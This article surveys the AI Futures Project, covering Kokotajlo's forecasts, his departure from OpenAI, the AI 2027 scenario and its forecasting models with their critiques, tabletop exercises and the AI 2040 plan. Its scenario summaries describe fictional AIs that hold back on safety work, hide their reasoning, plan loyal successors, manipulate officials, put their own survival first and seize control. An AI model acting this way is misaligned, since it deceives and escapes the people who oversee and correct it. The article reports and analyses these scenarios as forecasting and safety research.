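# The AI Futures Project and its forecasts, from Kokotajlo's OpenAI exit to late 2026

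## From OpenAI to an independent forecasting group

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that forecasts how advanced AI may develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 and still leads it. The group lists two big projects so far on its blog, AI 2027 and AI 2040. AI 2027, the better known, is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and reach superintelligence within about a year. It drew attention partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021 that proved fairly accurate, and partly because of how he left OpenAI.

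### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, though definitions vary. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) quotes OpenAI's phrase, "generally smarter than humans". A June 2024 New York Times report, republished by the NZ Herald, used the term for a program that can do anything a human can. Two people who both expect "AGI by 2030" may therefore be forecasting different events. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

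Timelines are forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the period between the automation of coding or AI research and superintelligence, and people who expect a short one often call it an intelligence explosion. The case for a short takeoff rests on a feedback loop, which the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours explained in a video about AI 2027. Each generation of AI helps researchers build a more capable successor, which helps more, so progress speeds up. Whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down depends on how fast good research ideas get harder to find, and on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

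A forecaster's median is the date by which they give an event a 50% chance of happening, and the mode is the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. Timelines are often lopsided like this because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on it. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying.

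The last term is the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and records how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

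### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies long-run dangers from AI. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a history of the next five years, for an event called the Vignettes Workshop and posted it to the web forum LessWrong. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could, treated it as settled, then wrote the most plausible 2023 that could follow, and so on. He noted that in most stories the author instead picks an ending and arranges events to reach it. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his version, and he invited anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate forecast of their own from 2021.

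Much of the post held up. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2022 companies would tune language models into chatbots that were fun, erratic and shallow, and that people would pay for them anyway. For 2023 he predicted training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, with enough revenue to recoup the cost in a year or so. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the post with him for the magazine *Asterisk* and pointed out that OpenAI's revenue had reached about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. Kokotajlo also predicted that the United States and China would compete over chips, with export controls, but he dated this to 2024 and the controls came in late 2022.

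His best prediction was probably the one for 2025. In *What 2026 looks like* he wrote that "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and that developers would instead make models run longer before answering, inside what he called bureaucracies. These were programs in which many calls to a model divide up a job, exchange notes and check each other's work. Reasoning models and agent frameworks now do roughly this. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was with the technology of the day, and had been lucky with the exact years.

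Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were just as specific. He wrote at length about AI propaganda and predicted that by 2026 the internet would be splitting into separate territories, each with its own censorship, recommendation algorithms, email and payment services. Nothing like that happened. He told Collier that he was "probably just wrong about this overall", but added that nobody outside the platforms has good data on how much bots sway opinion. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories ran late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI agents to grow out of systems that learned to play the board game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025. Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy well, arrived in 2022, but agents came instead from training on math, coding and web-research problems. He also predicted in passing that Kamala Harris would win the 2024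 election.

Kokotajlo's forecasting record is good, but the people who graded it were not entirely neutral. Collier graded it in conversation with Kokotajlo. Alexander wrote "He got it all right" and partly retracted it in the next line. He had by then been volunteering for Kokotajlo's group for about six months. Kokotajlo conceded that his predictions about the chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge properly.

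A LessWrong commenter, Thane (2025), asked whether Kokotajlo had been unusually good at predicting or had just been watching the right things when few others were. Kokotajlo replied that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the post about right in 2021, and that people make unusually good predictions by paying attention to the right things early and then extrapolating simply. That's a fair answer, but far more people watch AI closely now, so the same habit should give him less of an advantage. He also told Thane that AI 2027 felt more speculative to him than the 2021 post, because it covers about two years of ordinary progress and then an intelligence explosion, for which there is no trend to extend.

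### Leaving OpenAI

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. He had meant to continue the 2021 story past 2026, but according to Alexander his job limited what he could speculate about in public, and the sequel didn't appear. In his job before OpenAI, he had thought AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024, according to the NZ Herald, he saw a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

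Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had safety procedures but they rarely slowed anything down. His main example was a board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models before release. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, using what some OpenAI staff believed was an early GPT-4, and that the board did nothing when it found out. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this at the time, saying the tests had used no OpenAI models. In 2023 Kokotajlo told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman agreed but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human level. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate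 that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement, whose terms Kelsey Piper made public in May 2024 in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that the agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth; TIME put it at about $2 million.

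Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's article, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the company's message to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still held his. Some later accounts get this wrong. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2025, for example, the host said that refusing to sign had meant giving up millions of dollars. Because he expected to lose the money when he refused, his refusal is still fairly strong evidence that he meant what he said about the company, though it has no bearing on whether his forecasts are right.

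### The letter and the TIME article

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that Kokotajlo had helped organize, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI, six of whom withheld their names, and two were from Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent academics in AI, endorsed it. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories don't involve any.

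They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through an employee's vested equity.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.
3. A culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

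The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide when the other processes had failed. The signatories softened it by agreeing that staff should use the anonymous channel first, once one exists. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", but a company hotline offers much less than a channel that also reaches regulators and outsiders.

In October Kokotajlo made a broader proposal with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center. They still disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September, but they agreed that the public knew too little. They warned in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a company could build systems with world-changing capabilities more or less in secret, and that this was closer to the status quo than they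 would like.

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose when a model in development first reaches a major new capability, as defined by the company's own safety plan. A company could do this anonymously through the federal AI Safety Institute and wouldn't have to explain how it achieved the capability. Companies should also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users can tell intended behavior from unintended. They should publish their safety cases too, which are the arguments for why a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact these, and regulators would not have to approve them. For whistleblowers, the two proposed starting from the protections in the final version of SB 1047. The proposals are deliberately mild, asking companies to disclose information without by themselves stopping companies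 from doing anything. This is largely why Ball could sign them despite disagreeing with Kokotajlo about the bill.

### The new group

Kokotajlo signed that article as executive director of the AI Futures Project. The organization's original legal name was Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo founded it to produce the sequel he had promised in 2021, and work on what became AI 2027 began in the summer of 2024.

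Eli Lifland had a record in conventional forecasting, in which people assign probabilities to narrow questions and are scored once the answers are known. He ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard when AI 2027 came out, and had co-founded Sage, which builds interactive explainers about AI. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. At the project, he worked on policy and on what goals AI systems might acquire. Romeo Dean, who studied computer science at Harvard, forecast the production and use of AI chips. Jonas Vollmer was chief operating officer and handled communications. He had spent 11 years founding and running AI safety nonprofits, and he also worked at Macroscopic Ventures, a venture capital firm with an early stake in Anthropic. Alexander volunteered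 part-time as a writer.

In a fundraising appeal on the site Manifund, the AI Futures Project (2025) argued that many influential people were barely paying attention to AGI. It said that those trying to make AGI go well often made avoidable mistakes because they had no detailed picture of how it might arrive, such as underestimating the effect of AI that companies use internally before releasing it and giving too little weight to the US executive branch. The team proposed to write detailed forecasts, make recommendations and present both to decision-makers, partly through tabletop exercises (role-played simulations). It gave a 50–75% probability that the exercises would be a priority in the second half of 2025, and 25–50% for new endings to AI 2027, including one with longer timelines.

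Kokotajlo told Collier that he sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting. A table of probabilities is easier to check, but writing out each step of a story shows the author whether a future is coherent, and sometimes one that looked absurd turns out to consist of reasonable steps. Writing a scenario also raises questions nobody had thought to ask. Kokotajlo began to wonder how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings only because his 2021 story had reached the point where they would. Scenarios also give people who argue in abstractions such as "fast takeoff" something specific to disagree about. Decision-makers benefit in a similar way, because anyone who writes down what happens each month must decide who has access to the best model that month, which makes internal use hard to overlook.

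The drawback of a detailed story is that it is almost certainly false as a whole. If it has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Kokotajlo accepts this and told Collier that every added layer of speculation lowers the probability. Readers may not adjust for this, since a vivid account tends to feel more likely than a vague one. Collier said that parts of AI 2027 had read to her like science fiction.

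In April 2025 the AI Futures Project sought $1.9 million to $4.7 million to keep operating through 2026 and hire up to five people. In September 2025 it announced $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that backs work on AI risk, and $3.05 million from private donors, and said that most of its funding gap was now filled. The fund also promised to match the next $500,000 in donations. Austin Chen, who approved the group's appeal for Manifund, had questioned whether it needed more researchers and suggested hiring people who could write and produce for a wide audience.

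The AI Futures Project's staff page now lists seven people, and Vollmer is not among them. Kokotajlo is executive director, Larsen and Lifland are research leads, and Dean is a researcher. The other three are newer. Brendan Halstead is a researcher who works on forecasting AI capabilities. Lauren Mangla, the managing director, came from the AI safety research center Constellation and handles communications, hiring and the tabletop exercises. Nicole Sanna, the chief of staff, leads operations. Most of the project's money still comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

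## AI 2027: the story, the models behind it and the disputes over them

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onward. They invented the company to avoid singling out a real one, and they assume its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and each of its agents helps build the next.

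AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with a number called the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including time spent waiting for experiments to run. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which supplies about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

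| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

### The story up to the vote

In the story, 2026 is fairly ordinary. Agent-1 codes well but needs careful management, and junior programmers struggle to find work. China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts merging its companies' research around one firm, DeepCent, and builds a huge data center at a nuclear plant.

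In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, because its safety team has found that the model might be able to escape and copy itself onto other servers if it tried. China steals the model in February, using an insider's credentials to get into 25 servers. Each server sends out 4% of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and China has all of them within two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

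Agent-3 automates coding in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of it and the judgment to pick good experiments is harder to train. Earlier models wrote out their reasoning in English, but Agent-3 reasons in long strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says its story would be considerably more hopeful if AI kept reasoning in English, because people would notice bad intentions much more easily.

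By September Agent-4 gets through a year of algorithmic research every week. It is also misaligned: its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at tasks, and outside a few areas the graders couldn't tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 therefore cares about succeeding and pushing research forward, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain catches it through circumstantial evidence. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the researchers add random noise to the model, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts of deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to have them. AI 2027 adds that such scheming could very plausibly go unnoticed.

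In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to The New York Times. The government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one version of the story and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

### Two endings

In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it, and Agent-5 is superintelligent by December 2027. It makes itself indispensable to officials and generals. After an arms buildup, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty in 2029 that hands control to a joint successor. People think the successor will protect both nations, but it serves only the two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

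In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict each other, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but has a multiplier of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. To make up for the lost time, the President moves most of the rival American companies' chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's researchers produce an aligned successor within about three months, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028. The world ends up rich and peaceful, but a committee of executives and officials controls the AI. AI 2027 includes a note saying that this ending, which depends on a lot of luck, is not a recommendation.

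Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first. They say they worked forward one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They called the result their "best guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy. They trusted the part up to the end of 2026 much more than the rest. They thought the 2027 leap from AI that does most of an engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything could go up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

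### From 15-minute tasks to a superhuman coder

Five research supplements accompany the story, and two of them contain most of the reasoning behind its dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. To meet the paper's definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Nikola Jurkovic collaborated from outside the group, and professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch added their own estimates.

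The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but about every 3.5 months since 2024, and the two forecasters settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work. Lifland chose ten years because he thought METR's tidy tasks were so much easier than real work that ten years of them corresponded to six months of it.

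At 2,000 working hours a year, a 15-minute horizon must double ten times to reach Jurkovic's threshold and about sixteen times to reach Lifland's. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold in late 2028 and Lifland's in 2031, which is too late for the story. Two kinds of acceleration bring the dates forward. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the trend might also be superexponential for other reasons, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. They argued that a person who can handle a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two is harder.

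In their superexponential version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time for *n* doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Ten doublings take about 29 months and sixteen take about 37, so the horizon now reaches Jurkovic's threshold in August 2027 and Lifland's in spring 2028, even without counting any speedup in research from AI. But 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are included. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by December 2028.

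Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more elaborate method called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test made up of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between the test and the real job. Lifland's median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

- 18 for handling longer tasks
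- 3 for large codebases
- 6 for working without ready-made tests and clear instructions
- 1.4 for several interlocking projects
- 1.7 for the specialized work of an AI company
- 6.9 for becoming cheap and fast enough
- 5.5 for anything he had failed to think of

These add up to about 42 months, which pass more quickly on the calendar as AI speeds up research. The FutureSearch forecasters' gaps add up to about 75, mostly because they allowed 18 months for working without feedback and 15 for the unknown. The three sets of medians for a superhuman coder came out like this in April 2025:

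| Forecaster | Time horizons | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall view (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz called the other forecasts "excellently done" but expected superhuman coding to arrive years later. The forecasters had the same method and evidence, so the five-year gap between Jurkovic's forecast and FutureSearch's comes almost entirely from differences in judgment.

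### From coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. For each step, they guessed how many years human researchers would need on their own, with no increase in the computing power for training, then divided by the speedup from AI.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date | Date in the story |
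|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | assumed | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

Four years of human work take about four months if research starts at 5 times normal speed and ends at 25 times. The later steps are much bigger, but the multipliers grow too, so more than a century of human research takes about a year. The story reaches superintelligence four months before the model's median.

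The forecast depends mostly on its multipliers, the estimates of how much AI would speed up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and choose the next ones. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If half of a job can't go any faster, speeding up the other half can at most double the overall speed. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* objects that the estimates of how long each step would take humans alone rest on "educated guesswork". Kokotajlo and Lifland largely accept this, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. Their 80% interval for how long humans alone would need for the last step runs from 2.4 years to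 a million years. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the one-year median is not very informative by itself.

### The physicist's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a critique of the timelines supplement that was almost as long as the supplement. Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication, then replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. The two awarded the physicist a $500 bounty for pointing out mistakes.

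The physicist objected most to the shape of the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the 10% figure with no uncertainty and little justification, though it was among the most important numbers in the model. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fit about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then. Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary". He also dropped the argument that AI progress was accelerating because companies now release models sooner after finishing them. The physicist had shown that this, if it was evidence of anything, was evidence against acceleration. Lifland still thought acceleration likely at long horizons, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one day to ten. In May, he had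 already revised the model to vary the 10% figure and let the acceleration start later.

The starting horizon also has little effect on when the superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings. These would take more than 13 years on a steady trend, but on the superexponential curve they delay the threshold by only 15 months. In the user's simulation, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters answered that their preferred method relies less on this curve. It does, but longer tasks are still the biggest single item in Lifland's list of gaps.

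The model also fitted the past badly. When the physicist ran its research speedup backward, AI progress in 2025 came out 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3–30%. Lifland replied that he and Kokotajlo hadn't had time to look into this closely. In December 2025 the team disclosed a bug in the same calculation. In their example, the code produced a multiplier of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. The error made the median about nine months too early. The intended formula never drops below 1 when run backward, so it avoids the problem the physicist noticed.

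The rest of the critique was about presentation. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates, agreed that the write-up should have made this clear, and thought RE-Bench might not belong in the model. Alexander and Kokotajlo had also shared a graph of rising time horizons from the AI 2027 website as the forecast's prediction, but the model hadn't produced it. The graph's caption had each doubling taking 15% less time than the last, while the model used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that it didn't represent them, and apologized.

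Lifland's May revision had moved his model medians to 2029 and 2030, though it still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't move the team's overall median much, then edited this to say it plausibly could. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both supplements in December and put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had.

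The physicist thought people should make plans that work under extreme uncertainty rather than rely on a model like this one. Lifland defended it as the "least bad" available and said that publishing it let others see where the numbers came from. He has a point, since readers can't find a nine-month error in a forecast based on unexplained intuition. But the model only works out what follows from its authors' guesses, so readers who took the graphs and code as independent evidence for 2027 were mostly seeing those guesses restated. Lifland agreed that the model's many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it.

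### Long chains and slow adoption

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page thanks Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of language models, for reviewing the text. He objected that the scenario depends on a long chain of assumptions, any of which could fail. The newsletter article *When Decades Become Days* similarly breaks the case for a short timeline into four requirements. The authors reply that they chose to depict one of many possible futures in detail. The assumptions also aren't independent. Lifland and Jurkovic made their gap estimates rise and fall together because, if one skill turns out to be easy for AI, others probably will too. Multiplying separate probabilities would therefore make the forecast look less likely than it is. Many of the details also aren't essential to the forecast. Without the Chinese theft, for instance, OpenBrain could still automate its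 research. Marcus's objection is strongest against the steps that everything else depends on, above all the one from automated coding to automated research, and adding detail to the story doesn't make that step more likely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. An invention has an effect only once people use it, and organizations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work.

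Slow adoption hardly affects the AI 2027 scenario at first, because OpenBrain is its own main customer and can use a new model the day it works. In October 2027, with superhuman AI researchers running inside the company, AI does only a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by one percentage point. The scenario departs from Narayanan and Kapoor's view in 2028, when superintelligent AI wins over officials and directs factory workers by phone. By the end of that year, new factories in zones without the usual red tape are making a million robots a month. In his summary for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dated the automation of most of the economy to about 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would overcome obstacles to adoption so quickly. They would also expect delays in AI research itself, so the dispute extends to how much AI would multiply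 the speed of that research.

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint piece, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, that such an AGI would not be normal if it came soon, and that it may not come this decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI companies should be more transparent, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

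## Public reach, tabletop exercises and the AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project counted about a million unique visitors to AI 2027 soon after its release in April 2025. The New York Times covered it, as did podcasts including Dwarkesh Patel's and one from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that it had spread further than the team expected. According to the introduction to Luisa Rodriguez's 2026 podcast interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it. Vice President JD Vance also read it, Axios reported in *First look*.

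Many of the scenario's admirers didn't share its forecast. The group's list of favorable reactions includes Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who hold views similar to the group's, and Dean Ball, who doesn't. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, made a token donation even though he expects substantially slower progress. He called the scenario "scarily plausible" and said it had made him more aware of questions such as whether an AI will try to align its successor. The group picked its list for a fundraising appeal, so it isn't a fair sample of reactions. Vance may well have read the scenario without believing it.

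### The tabletop exercise

The group's role-playing exercises reach far fewer people than its website but involve them much more. Each exercise has 8 to 14 players and takes about four hours, though one participant's lasted more than six. Players take roles such as the US president, China or the chief executive of a leading AI company, and try to act as that person or country would. The AI Futures Project had run about 35 exercises by the time of its 2025 appeal. It offered them to AI companies and policymakers, and planned several in Washington that May for senior officials. Two people told the group that playing had led them to change careers.

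In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a 2025 game. A dozen people sat around a conference table, in roles that included a US president, the president's chief of staff and the entire AI safety community, played by one man. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable every round, at the pace set out in AI 2027. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. Adler notes that he isn't superintelligent, so his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

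Another player compared two games that differed mainly in which government wanted to pause AI. In the first, the US administration was more competent and more worried about extinction than the organizers expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, but it also regarded American dominance through AI as unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

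The player attributed this to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can return to a race it expects to win, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second, China had little to offer an American government that didn't care about the risk of AI takeover.

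The AI in the second game sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehavior, which this AI avoided anyway. Everyone important soon had AI advisers, and the AIs used any conflict between people to advance their goals. People under their influence rewrote the document that set out how the AI should behave. The player wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive.

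Two games can't show that American leadership decides the outcome. The AI's goals come from a random draw, so the second AI may have been more dangerous than the first. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to act. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

The exercises also have more general weaknesses as evidence. Demand for them has spread by word of mouth from satisfied players, so participants probably take rapid AI progress more seriously than most officials do. In a game like Adler's, players can't discover that AI research has hit a bottleneck, because its speed is fixed in advance. The team also drew on about 25 exercises to write AI 2027 and then based later exercises on it, so a game that resembles the scenario does little to confirm it.

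The facilitator's rulings also matter. One participant wished the game could respond accurately to players' more creative strategies, but the facilitator only had time to improvise quick decisions. The participant had learned about as much from a different, 90-minute AI simulation.

The games are more useful for finding problems than for estimating how likely an outcome is. For example, a company can check whether its safety tests would catch an AI that seeks power while remaining polite, even if the company doubts everything else that happened in the game.

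### AI 2040: Plan A

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, says one strong criticism of AI 2027 was that it never told readers what to do. On July 9, 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) responded in *AI 2040*, which announced a second long scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. They recommend it as the "least bad plan" they know of. It assumes the US government makes good choices throughout, and is meant to show China and everyone else behaving realistically. Kokotajlo calls the method scenario scrutiny, which means writing out a policy year by year to expose problems that a short proposal can hide.

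The main steps are:

1. In 2027 Congress passes a modest AI transparency law.
2. In 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over whether to race China or make a deal with it.
3. The president then proposes joint regulation to China, which agrees.
4. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise together.
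5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches top human experts, and put huge numbers of copies to work on alignment.
6. In 2040, once people have very strong reasons to trust the AIs, they give them control of things like nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after.

The Planned Obsolescence blog's post *Total research transparency would be nice* sums the plan up as an arms control deal that has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but isn't listed as an author, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can inspect their factories and let them sell only to licensed buyers. Most existing chips sit in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records can lead inspectors to many of the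 others. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

Both countries then move their chips to registered data centers, where the other side's inspectors check that monitoring equipment works. Alexander thinks the equipment could be ready in one to two years. According to Rodriguez's interview, the first installations would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Companies would also have to publish their research, including how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that this meant "everything but the model weights".

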